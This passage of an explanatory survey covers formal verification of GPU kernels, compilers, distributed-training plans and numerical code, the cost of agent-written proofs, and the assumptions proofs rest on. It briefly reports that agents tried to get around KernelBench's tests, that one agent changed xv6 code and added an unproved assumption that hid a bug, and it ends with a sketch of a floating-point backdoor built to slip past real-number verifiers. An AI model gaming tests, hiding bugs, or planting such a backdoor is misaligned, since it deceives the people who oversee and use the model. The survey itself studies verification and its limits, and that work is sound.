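The proofs don't check that the kernel computes the right result, so cuda-oxide will accept a kernel with `a[i] - b[i]` where the programmer meant `a[i] + b[i]`. Testing makes this less of a drawback, because a comparison with PyTorch on almost any input would expose the wrong sign. Tests are much worse at finding races and stray writes, which the proofs do cover. A subtle error in a formula, such as the one in FlagGems' instance normalization, could still escape both the proofs and the tests. Pasham also warns that the preview lacks some instructions and probably has soundness gaps, so it might accept an unsafe kernel.

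### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What the user writes | What the proof covers | Kernels it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | The kernel in a new language, its specification and its proof | Memory safety, no races, the right formula | New or rewritten kernels |
| ProofWright | A PyTorch program (agents add the notes) | Memory safety and no races; the right formula for element-wise kernels | CUDA code that VerCors can handle |
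| TensorLean | A specification and sometimes hints | Memory safety, no races, termination, output within a tolerance | Compiled PTX, including FlashAttention-4 |
| Proofs by Koska and colleagues | A specification and a long Lean proof | The right formula at every allowed size | Small hand-written PTX kernels |
| cuda-oxide | The kernel in Rust and the properties to prove | Array bounds, shared-memory races, barriers | New or rewritten kernels |

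An engineer who already runs FlashAttention would get the most from TensorLean, which can check the code in use and has found bugs in it. Kuiper better suits a team starting a new library that expects to need each kernel in many sizes, layouts and number formats, because one proof covers them all. The team would have to accept slower kernels on recent GPUs until Kuiper supports asynchronous copies.

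When agents write the proofs, people still have to read the specification. A matrix product's specification is one line, but TensorLean's specifications average about 69 lines per kernel instance, and a mistake in any line could make a proof worthless. Agents have tried to get around KernelBench's tests and might also write specifications that are too weak, so Martínez and Sorensen told their agents to reuse existing specifications wherever possible.

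## Verifying compilers, distributed training and numerical code

Kernels might be unusually easy to verify, since they are short and a slower version usually defines the correct output. Compilers and training frameworks are far larger, and verifying every line of one would take years. Researchers can often check the program's output instead.

### Proving each compilation correct

Suppose a compiler replaces `x * 2` with `x + x`. One way to trust the result is to prove that the compiler is correct for every program. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof of this kind. Translation validation is less ambitious. After the compiler runs, a separate checker tries to prove that this output computes the same function as the input, which here takes one line of algebra. The compiler may still have bugs that other programs would trigger, but they can't affect this result.

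The checker uses only the compiler's input and output, so developers can change the compiler without redoing a proof about it. But they have to run the checker on every program, and it may fail to find a proof even when the compilation is correct. An equivalence checker for kernels does the same job when its reference is the compiler's input.

Developers can also prove that a compiler's individual rules are correct. In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this for XLA's algebraic simplifier, the part of Google's compiler that replaces small groups of array operations with faster equivalents. For example, a program that adds two zeros to the start of a list and then three more could add all five at once. But this operation, called padding, can also take a negative amount, which removes numbers. Padding [5, 7] by −1 gives [7], and padding that by 1 gives [0, 7], whereas a single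 padding of 0 gives [5, 7]. The rule therefore needs a precondition, such as that neither amount is negative.

XLA's developers rely on unit tests for these rules, and most of the rules should work for arrays with any number of dimensions. A rule can work for lists and fail for tables. Take one program that keeps the first half of an array along each dimension (rounding up), and another that keeps every second element. Both then set an element to zero if all its indices, counted from zero, are at least 1. From the list [1, 2, 3], the first program gets [1, 2] and the second gets [1, 3], and both end with [1, 0]. For a 3-by-3 table, the results differ:

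$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\4&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\7&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Nobody can check every number of dimensions separately, but Arora and colleagues proved that a small number is enough. Suppose a rule fails for an array with many dimensions. Each condition in the rule forces the counterexample to keep at most one of them. If the rule reads the array in several places, each pair of places requires at most one more, to keep the two places distinct. Removing any other dimension leaves a smaller array on which the rule still fails. A rule with m conditions that reads one array in n places therefore needs checking only up to

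$$m + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

dimensions (or one, if the formula gives zero). The padding rule has two conditions and reads the array in one place, so checking one and two dimensions covers every case. If a rule treats some dimensions differently from others, TensorRight calculates a limit for each group. It leaves the lengths as unknown integers, so the SMT solver covers all sizes at once.

Arora and colleagues tried to express and prove all 175 of the simplifier's rules:

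| Kind of rule | Rules in XLA | Expressed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple operations on each element | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| Exponentials, powers and similar | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums, matrix products and convolutions | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| Rules that depend on memory layout | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| Total | 175 | 121 | 115 |

TensorRight proved 108 of the rules in less than a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. More than half of the rules it couldn't express involve operations that merge and split dimensions, such as reshape, which might turn a 2-by-6 table into a 3-by-4 one. TensorRight can't handle each dimension in the same way for these operations. Other rules need functions that the solvers don't support, such as logarithms. Of the six rules that TensorRight could express but not prove, three timed out and three need facts about sums that it lacks. Most rules with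 sums also needed a hint from a person about which terms on the two sides correspond.

The proofs apply to the rules as Arora and colleagues restated them in TensorRight's language, so XLA's C++ code could still implement a proven rule incorrectly. The simplifier is only one part of XLA, and the 2025 bug at Anthropic, which involved a fast approximate operation, was probably outside it.

TensorRight can also help developers write more general rules. One XLA rule merges padding into a convolution, but it skips some cases where the padding also puts zeros between the elements. A comment in the code reads, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". Arora and colleagues worked out the general formula. If the convolution spaces its inputs d places apart and the padding puts p zeros between neighbors, the new spacing is d + d · p. With d = 2 and p = 1, neighbors end up four places apart. TensorRight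 proved the general rule, so the developers could drop the restriction.

### Splitting a training run across machines

A plan for distributed training is similar to a compiled program, because it should compute the same thing as the single-machine version. Even a tiny matrix product can go wrong:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} = 1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 4 = 11.$$

One machine holds 1 and 3 and multiplies them to get 3. Another holds 2 and 4 and gets 8. Adding the two results gives 11, but if the plan averages them by mistake, both machines continue with 5.5. If it leaves out the exchange, one machine continues with 3 and the other with 8. Neither mistake necessarily causes a crash.

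The averaging mistake is easy to make because averaging is often right elsewhere in the same plan. When machines process different training examples and the loss is the average over all of them, their gradients (the calculated directions for adjusting the model) should be averaged too. An equivalence checker catches the mistake by comparing

$$x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{x_1w_1 + x_2w_2}{2}.$$

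These are equal only if the sum happens to be zero, so the solver quickly finds a counterexample.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, applied this idea to plans for some of the largest open models. They first searched the histories of three training frameworks, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, and found 79 bugs in how the frameworks split the work. Developers and users needed months of discussion to track down one incorrect scaling of the loss in Megatron-LM. Such bugs are hard to catch by testing because splitting a sum changes its rounding, and because no single machine could do the full training run for comparison.

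The TrainVerify tool works with nnScaler, which can produce both a single-machine version of a training step and a plan for running it on many machines. Both include the model's predictions, the gradients and the parameter update. TrainVerify also records how the pieces in the plan relate to the original arrays. In the example, it would record that the 3 and the 8 are partial values that add up to the product.

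The formula for a whole network would be far too long for a solver, so TrainVerify divides both versions into matching stages. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do too. If every stage passes, the two versions agree from beginning to end. The proofs don't depend on one another, so the tool can run many in parallel.

A single stage may still involve millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the arrays before it calls the solver, relying on the same similarity between output cells that lets Racer reuse proofs. The inner dimension of a matrix product can't shrink to 1, because the sum would then have only one term, with no addition to check. If an operation splits one dimension into two, the product of the two sizes must still equal the size of the dimension that was split.

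Lu and colleagues proved that a result for the small arrays carries over to the large ones. The proof mainly uses the fact that when an operation moves to the next output cell, the positions it reads shift by a fixed amount. So if both versions match at the cells whose indices are all 0 or 1, they match at every cell, just as two straight lines that agree at 0 and 1 agree everywhere. Sums need a separate argument by induction, and a few operations that fit neither pattern, such as choosing the largest values in a list, need special treatment.

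Shrinking makes the cost almost independent of the original array sizes. It depends much more on how many layers the model has and how many ways the plan divides the work:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 |
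| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 |

All of this ran on one 32-core server with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues estimate in their conference slides that training Llama 3 took about three months and $100 million, and training DeepSeek-V3 about two months and $6 million. Nine hours on one server is little by comparison. Like a proof about a kernel, TrainVerify's result covers every value the parameters could take.

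nnScaler generated these plans, so they aren't the ones that Meta and DeepSeek used. The plan for the largest DeepSeek model, for instance, only approximates the official setup. Real runs may also depart from the single-machine program on purpose. To reduce communication, developers of models such as DeepSeek-V3 often limit which machines' experts a token can use. TrainVerify lets users remove this limit before the comparison, but the proof then doesn't cover its effect.

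Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on 14 real bugs, which they recreated in plans for the smallest Llama model. It caught each one within a minute. It also revealed three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, which nnScaler's developers confirmed. In one, the plan split a text across machines but didn't split the table of position values to match, so each machine treated its part as the beginning of the text. If two machines shared an eight-word text, the fifth word would be encoded as if it were the first. The other two kinds broke the rules for a well-formed plan but hadn't led to wrong results in the observed cases.

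TrainVerify checks only the plan. It assumes that the kernels and the communication library work correctly, and it doesn't cover bugs in how programs manage memory buffers. It wouldn't have caught the swapped matrices that Amazon found in its checks of gpt-oss-20b, because that error occurred while the model was being loaded, before any training step. It also can't read plans directly from Megatron-LM, which expresses them as ordinary code. Someone would first have to extract the operations and record how the pieces fit together.

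Other tools compare such plans by applying rewrite rules to both versions until both have the same form. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) lists Aerify, Entangle and Scalify as examples. Its own method compares implementations of one model in different frameworks and looks for new rules during the check. This could be useful when a company trains a model with one framework and serves it with another.

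### Partial checks for AI agents

A check can be useful even if it falls well short of proving two programs equivalent. *Ave* (Mai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a language for writing GPU kernels that lets them label data and state which labels must match. In the small matrix product 1×3 + 2×4 = 11, 1 and 3 would carry the label "position 0", and 2 and 4 the label "position 1". If an agent rearranges the data for speed and accidentally pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, the result is 10 instead of 11. Ave reports which numbers were wrongly paired and in which thread.

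The compiler tracks the labels through every copy and rearrangement, and an SMT solver looks for a mismatch. The labels don't exist in the finished kernel, so they don't slow it down. In one example, an agent working on an attention kernel moved part of the data into shared memory but read it back in the old order. The code compiled, but Ave reported a specific case in thread 0 where the labels didn't match. In the next round the agent corrected the order, and the kernel passed.

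Mai and colleagues measured the checks' effect on 60 KernelBench tasks. Each task asked for three difficult optimizations, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent applied all three. The checks raised the number of successes from 20 to 43 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 8 to 42 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a separate experiment on attention, the full system produced a kernel about three times as fast as the one it produced without the checks, because the agent needed them to repair a faulty rearrangement. Each round of checks on the attention kernel took at most 40 milliseconds.

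These checks aren't proofs of correctness, and Mai and colleagues don't present them as such. A kernel that pairs the right numbers and then averages the products would pass despite returning the wrong answer, 5.5. The compiler also can't track data once a kernel writes it to global memory, so it can't check that each token in a mixture-of-experts model reaches the right expert. The agents fill in the label checks from expert-written templates, and they may add none. Unit tests are still necessary, and Ave runs them after the label checks.

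### Gradients and random noise

Researchers had already proved a small training system correct in 2017. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a system called Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean. They illustrate their method with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its derivative is 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to

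$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for most x. The right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the code. A test at x = 0 would miss the mistake, because both sides equal 1/2 there.

Certigrad trains models that make random choices during the calculation, so it gets a slightly different gradient each time. Its main theorem is that these gradients are right on average:

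$$\mathbb{E}[\text{computed gradient}] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}].$$

Gradient code is hard to test because a wrong gradient looks much like a noisy one, and a programmer may blame slow training on the data or the model. Selsam and colleagues started with a program that always returned zero and used the unfinished proof to work out the correct program. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and the proof exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code.

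On two processor cores, Certigrad trained a small model of handwritten digits as well as TensorFlow did, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. Certigrad spent most of its running time multiplying matrices, which it left to Eigen, an unverified library. Its theorem also assumes exact real numbers. Selsam and colleagues found this way of developing software less mentally demanding than usual, but they say it substantially increased the overall workload, partly because they had to build the mathematical libraries themselves.

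Later projects could start from Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics. One is SampCert, which *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published results, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was included. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients have a disease. It could draw the noise from a discrete Laplace distribution, in which each step away from zero is, for example, half as likely as the step before:

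$$P(\text{noise}=k) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{-|k|}.$$

If the true count is 100, the hospital publishes 103 with probability 1/24, and if it is 101, the probability is 1/12. One patient can change the probability of any published number by at most a factor of two, so an outsider learns little about that patient.

A small bug in the code that draws the noise can destroy this guarantee. If the code never returned anything above 2, a hospital with 100 cases could never publish 103, but one with 101 could. Anyone who already knew about the other 100 cases and saw 103 would know that the last patient had the disease too. Tests can compare only a sample of the noise with the intended distribution, so they may miss an error in its rare values. SampCert's proofs show that its code samples exactly from the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions. Its developers could also optimize the code aggressively,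 because the proof would fail if an optimization changed the distribution. They report that their Gaussian sampler is faster than an earlier one by Canonne and colleagues.

### Short definitions and complicated code

These projects succeed for much the same reason that kernel verification does. The right answer has a short definition, and the complexity comes from computing it quickly or on many machines. For Certigrad the definition is one equation, and for SampCert it is a formula for a probability. Vu and Tan similarly observe that when a correct kernel already exists, speed is the only reason to write a new one. Few other parts of a pipeline have such a convenient reference to check against.

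Some pipeline stages, such as judging the quality of training data or the helpfulness of an answer, have no formal definition of correctness. For these, developers use human ratings and trained classifiers, which they test by training a model and looking at the results. They also choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters) by experiment.

Even these stages contain some code with exact requirements. A script that shuffles images and captions must keep each caption with its image, and one that removes test questions from the training data must leave no exact copies. Engineers could also prove that a fast version of a quality filter keeps the same pages as a slow one, but both versions might still keep the wrong pages.

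## What proofs cost when code keeps changing

Even when code has a short definition of correctness, programmers may rewrite it every week, and a proof about last week's version doesn't cover this week's. This hardly matters for a checker like Racer, which finds its own proof and usually reruns in seconds. It matters much more for proofs that someone has to write, which for a long time took an enormous amount of work.

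### The price of seL4

The usual example is seL4, a verified microkernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, a 2025 article, reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code.

Changing verified code could also take a lot of work. In their 2009 paper on seL4, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that small local optimizations took little extra proof work. A new system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. But when they added a single-use permission for answering messages, they needed about a person-year to repair the proof. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions that proofs about the rest of the kernel relied on.

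Few companies would accept such costs for code they plan to replace next quarter. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, writes that until recently most projects concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they couldn't recoup the cost of formal methods.

### Repairing proofs with AI agents

A more recent operating system project suggests that proofs now take much less human effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like system from MIT. They used Claude Code agents to write 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the verification framework, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. Even if both researchers had worked every day, that would be less than seven person-months.

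The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two projects proved different properties and the xv6 project could build on an existing processor model. The xv6 proof still took far less human time, even though it has about 240 lines per line of code, ten times as many as seL4's. Nobody has to read those lines, but long proofs take longer to check, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich regularly had agents look for ways to make checking faster.

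The proof is about the compiled kernel, which makes it sensitive to tiny edits. For example, xv6 stores its processes in a list of 360-byte records, and to find a record's number it divides the record's distance from the start of the list by 360. Division is slow, so the GCC compiler replaces it with a division by 8, which is easy in binary, and a multiplication by a special constant. Keeping only the last few binary digits of the product then has the same effect as dividing by the remaining 45. If the machine kept eight digits, the constant would be 165. Record number 2 starts 720 bytes into the list, and

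$$\frac{720}{8}\times 165 = 14{,}850 = 58\times 256 + 2,$$

so the last eight digits give the correct answer, 2.

Adding one 8-byte field would make each record 368 bytes, or 16 × 23. The compiler would have to use a different constant, so the old proof would no longer match the program. Addresses elsewhere in the kernel would probably move too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would want to repair all the proofs after every compilation, but each time the two researchers changed xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

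Other projects also leave this work to agents. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov et al., 2026) reports 1,595 agent sessions on the decoder of a compression library. Agents wrote the proofs and updated them for revisions that a person had approved. Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's SymCrypt cryptography library, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (quoted in slides from Lean, 2026).

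Several hours is still too long to wait after every edit to a kernel under development. A programmer could instead test the experimental versions and repair the proof only for the version that goes into use.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest experiment so far used code that nobody had designed for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team worked with Theorem, which develops AI for program verification, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries using Claude. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing (running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes).

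A fuzz test tries millions of inputs, using a small program that passes each one to the library, for instance by calling an XML parser on it. The researchers used these programs as specifications for Claude's proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that a program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. It succeeded for 239 programs, but that count doesn't show how often it failed.

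The proofs apply to machine code for RISC-V processors, so they don't have to assume that the compiler is correct. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Others were logic errors, which can make a program do the wrong thing without crashing.

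Taking the specifications from existing tests saved a lot of work, but "doesn't crash" is a weak property. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. Claude therefore went further with the Linux kernel's zlib code and, according to OpenNET, proved that it follows the published standard for the format. That kind of proof is closer to what GPU kernels need, since a kernel can run without crashing and still return useless results, such as all zeros.

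### The price in tokens

AI companies charge by the token, so we can estimate what such proofs cost. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). If a line of proof averages ten tokens, writing 180 million lines once would cost $36,000 at that price, or about $290 per library. The real total was probably much higher, because agents also read files, reason about the problem and write proofs that fail. Ordinary scripts may have generated some of the lines, though, which would reduce the cost.

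Better figures are available for kernels. LARK's proofs each took between 63 million and 529 million input tokens, which would cost about $250 to $2,100 with Opus 5.5. But agents tend to resend the same text, and Franzen gives a price of only $0.20 per million tokens for input stored from earlier requests. If all the input qualified for that price, the range would be about $13 to $106. Output tokens would add to both estimates.

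Even the higher figure is less than many companies pay an engineer for a week, but it would add up if a team paid it for every small edit.

Theorem's AI system translated 1,276 statements in a textbook on formal logic from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. Theorem reports that this took about two person-days and estimates that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. A finished textbook is an unusually favorable case, though, because its authors had already decided what every statement should be.

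### The dispute over the Claude Agent SDK

Formalizing the Claude Agent SDK led to 16 fixes. Tolmach and Klaus write that some readers of Boris Cherny's post about the work concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others complained that nobody knew what the proofs verified.

Both sides had a point, since the bugs were real but the proofs were about Claude's own description of the code in Lean rather than the code itself. Suppose a program closes a connection when a request succeeds but not when it times out. If Claude's description leaves out timeouts, Claude can prove that every connection closes even though the program still has the bug.

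Tolmach and Klaus suggest two ways to strengthen the link. A translator with fixed rules could produce the Lean version, so people could check each rule once instead of checking every translation. A simpler option is to run the Lean version and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This would expose the missing timeout if one of the inputs caused a delay, but it wouldn't prove that the two match.

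So it makes sense to call the SDK run bug-finding. It's harder to say how much Lean contributed, since Claude might have found some of the same bugs just by reading the code. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. But category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in the Monad blockchain that were found during formal verification after Claude Opus 4.8 had missed them. Programmers will probably want to use both formal verification and code review by a model, starting with whichever takes less effort.

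*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) tried to remove people from the process almost entirely by having agents study a codebase, choose what to specify, and write the proofs. On three real codebases, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems means little by itself, because an agent can prove many facts that nobody needs, but the autopilot's developers can use the bug reports.

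### Work that still takes experts

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's instructions to their agents were about three times as long as their paper. Much of this effort went into choosing the right concepts. At first, for example, the agents described every file operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, which made the specifications so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They could finish them after the researchers made them describe files and directories instead.

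The agents also had trouble recognizing that a plan was failing. Some spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. One agent changed the xv6 code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. For three difficult parts of the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed three attempts before they understood the problem well enough to give a workable instruction.

Changing a specification was much slower than changing a proof, because many other files depended on the specification. While the researchers worked on the theorem that the `echo` command prints the right text, each revision took around an hour and often revealed only one new problem. For a kernel, this means a faster way to compute the same function is relatively easy to accommodate, but changing the function itself takes more work.

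A correct description of a program can also be hard to prove things about. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on AI-written formal models, gives the example of a sorting function. Lists are often easy to reason about from one end and difficult from the other, so someone may have to rewrite the function before they can complete the proof.

Hardware needs its own specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*, a 2026 paper on a processor proof, describes adding instructions that read and change a memory cell in a single step. An agent's initial definition put the new value into shared memory as soon as the instruction executed. This timing determines when other processor cores can see the value. The researchers required agents to get approval for any change to the agreed design or specifications, and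 they reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.

The amount of proof work also depends on the hardware. Leip (2026) says in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The x86 project combines AI models with expert guidance. Developers of GPU verifiers also have new hardware behavior to model whenever NVIDIA adds a feature, such as the asynchronous copies that Kuiper still lacks.

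Language models are getting better at writing specifications, at least for small problems. ScienceToStartup summarizes a test on CLEVER, a collection of programming problems in Lean, in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. Specifying production code involves questions that a short problem statement usually settles in advance. For a queue that several threads share, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether memory can run out, and which operations other threads can interrupt. These questions have to be answered by someone who knows how the program will use the queue.

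People also have to sort the reports, as Vu and Tan did with Racer's. An AI agent can save time by reproducing a wrong output before anyone reads the report, but maintainers still have to judge borderline cases like the missing wait in CUTLASS.

### When a proof pays

These costs suggest a simple rule. Let S be the cost of setting up the verification, which includes the specification and any new hardware model, and let r be the cost of checking or repairing the proof for each new version of the code. Let p be the chance that a version contains an error that tests would miss and the proof would catch, and d the damage that such an error would do. Over m versions, the proof saves money if

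$$S + m\,r < m\,p\,d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad S < m\,(p\,d - r).$$

If r is larger than pd, each new version makes the proof less worthwhile. This was usually the case when experts repaired proofs by hand, so the complaint about weekly changes was justified. If r is smaller, frequent rewrites become a reason to verify the code, because the same specification can be used to catch mistakes in many versions.

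Some invented but plausible figures show the difference:

| | Attention kernel, automatic recheck | Attention kernel, repair by hand | Data-cleaning script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup (S) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Recheck per version (r) | $100 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Chance of a silent error (p) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Damage from the error (d) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected damage avoided per version (pd) | $500 | $500 | $250 |
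| Versions needed to break even | 25 | never | 14 |

An attention kernel meets all the conditions. Its specification is short, and programmers keep rewriting the code while the function it computes stays the same. The kernel runs in every attention layer of a model, so a silent error can spoil an expensive training run or affect millions of answers. In this example, it may take 25 versions for the proof to break even, but a library with many sizes and number formats can reach that number quickly.

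The tradeoff is different for a researcher who writes an unusual attention kernel for one afternoon's experiment. The kernel may have only one or two versions, and a mistake in it wastes an afternoon. A Lean proof would not be worth writing, but running an existing equivalence checker could still be worthwhile, since it needs almost no setup if the kernel uses supported instructions.

The effort of setting up a proof is also easier to justify when many people share the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on software security, recommends starting with widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. FlashAttention's maintainers, for example, could produce one proof that benefits everyone who uses the library. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*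 also favors components with explicit boundaries and stable specifications, such as virtual machines, because other systems depend on them. Nethermind sells verification services, so it has reason to be optimistic, but its argument makes sense for kernels too.

A one-off data-cleaning script meets almost none of the conditions that would justify a proof. It might remove web page menus, discard very short pages and keep whatever looks like good writing. The last step has no precise specification, and even with one, the script would need to go through 14 versions to justify a proof. A person can learn more by reading a few hundred of the pages it kept and a few hundred it discarded.

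Even the script's exact requirements, such as leaving no copies of test questions, don't need a proof. The script runs on only one dataset, so its developers don't need to know how it would handle others. They can search the output for each test question. If the search works properly and finds nothing, they have the same guarantee for that dataset as a proof would give them. If the company later runs the script every night on new data, it can run the search every night too.

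## What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a kernel always depends on assumptions. Written out in full, a result for the tiled matrix multiplication kernel might begin by assuming that:

- the specification describes the product the programmer wants
- the GPU computes with exact real numbers
- the verifier's description of each PTX instruction is right
- `ptxas` translates the PTX into machine code correctly
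- the chip carries out that machine code without faults
- the program that checked the proof has no bug that affects it

If all of this holds, the kernel returns A × B for every pair of matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. People often report this conclusion without the assumptions. TxVerify, a verifier that Bohan Hou and Tianqi Chen introduced in November 2026, keeps the two separate. Wu and colleagues cite it for using a "core/assumption split" to verify production kernels at the PTX level. The separation lets readers see the assumptions and question them.

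The assumption about real numbers is false on every GPU. The others are usually true, but any of them can fail.

### Specifications that are too weak

Suppose a team verifies a sorting function and requires only that the result be in order, smallest first. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. The team could add that every item in the input must appear in the result, but the function could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The result has to contain each item exactly as often as the input does.

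The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives another example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes a short Lean statement that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

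A mistake is worse when it makes a statement too easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. But the tool declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the wrong answer becomes provable.

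Claude wrote valid specifications for nearly all of CLEVER's short problems, but language models do worse on harder material. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose graduate-level Lean statements compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5%. In another test, when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a distributed database, it returned essentially the published description of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

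People also read more into a checked proof than it contains. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers came with Lean code for 290 theorems, but Buzzard notes that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. After reading his post, the owners of a website with 26 Lean-checked results rechecked their own pages. They report in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* that 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files prove.

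The definition of a matrix product takes one line and is easy to check, but the statement of a recent Lean proof classifying the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard says he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The expression (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 1 in ordinary arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that a 32-bit float can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000.

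A verifier that uses real numbers can therefore approve a harmful edit. The Kahan summation that rescued the textbook kernel in KernelBench's matrix-vector task is a good example. For each new number x, it does this:

```
y = x - c
t = total + y
c = (t - total) - y
total = t
```

Suppose the total is 100,000,000, c is 0, and the next eight numbers are all 1. A plain loop loses every one of them and stays at 100,000,000. In Kahan's version, the first 1 also disappears from the total, but c becomes −1, so the next pass tries to add 2. After all eight, the total is 100,000,008, which is correct.

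In exact arithmetic, t − total always equals y, so c is always zero. An equivalence checker that works with real numbers would let a programmer delete the correction as dead code. The kernel would then fail KernelBench's test again.

Number formats cause similar trouble. Shah and Shrestha say a loose test can miss faults such as a kernel keeping its running total in 16 bits when the reference uses 32. In the usual 16-bit format, the numbers that can be represented above 2,048 are at least two apart, so a kernel that adds up 4,096 ones gets stuck at 2,048. A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic would still establish that the kernel and the reference are equal, although a test on those 4,096 ones would show that the kernel returns half the correct total.

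An attacker can use the gap on purpose. Imagine a network with a signal s that is 1 when a secret pattern appears in the image and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds a unit that computes

$$g = (100{,}000{,}000\,s + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000\,s$$

and adds 1,000 × (1 − g) to the score of a wrong label. With real numbers, g is always 1, so the extra term is zero and a verifier can ignore it. On a real computer, g drops to 0 when the pattern appears, and the wrong label wins.

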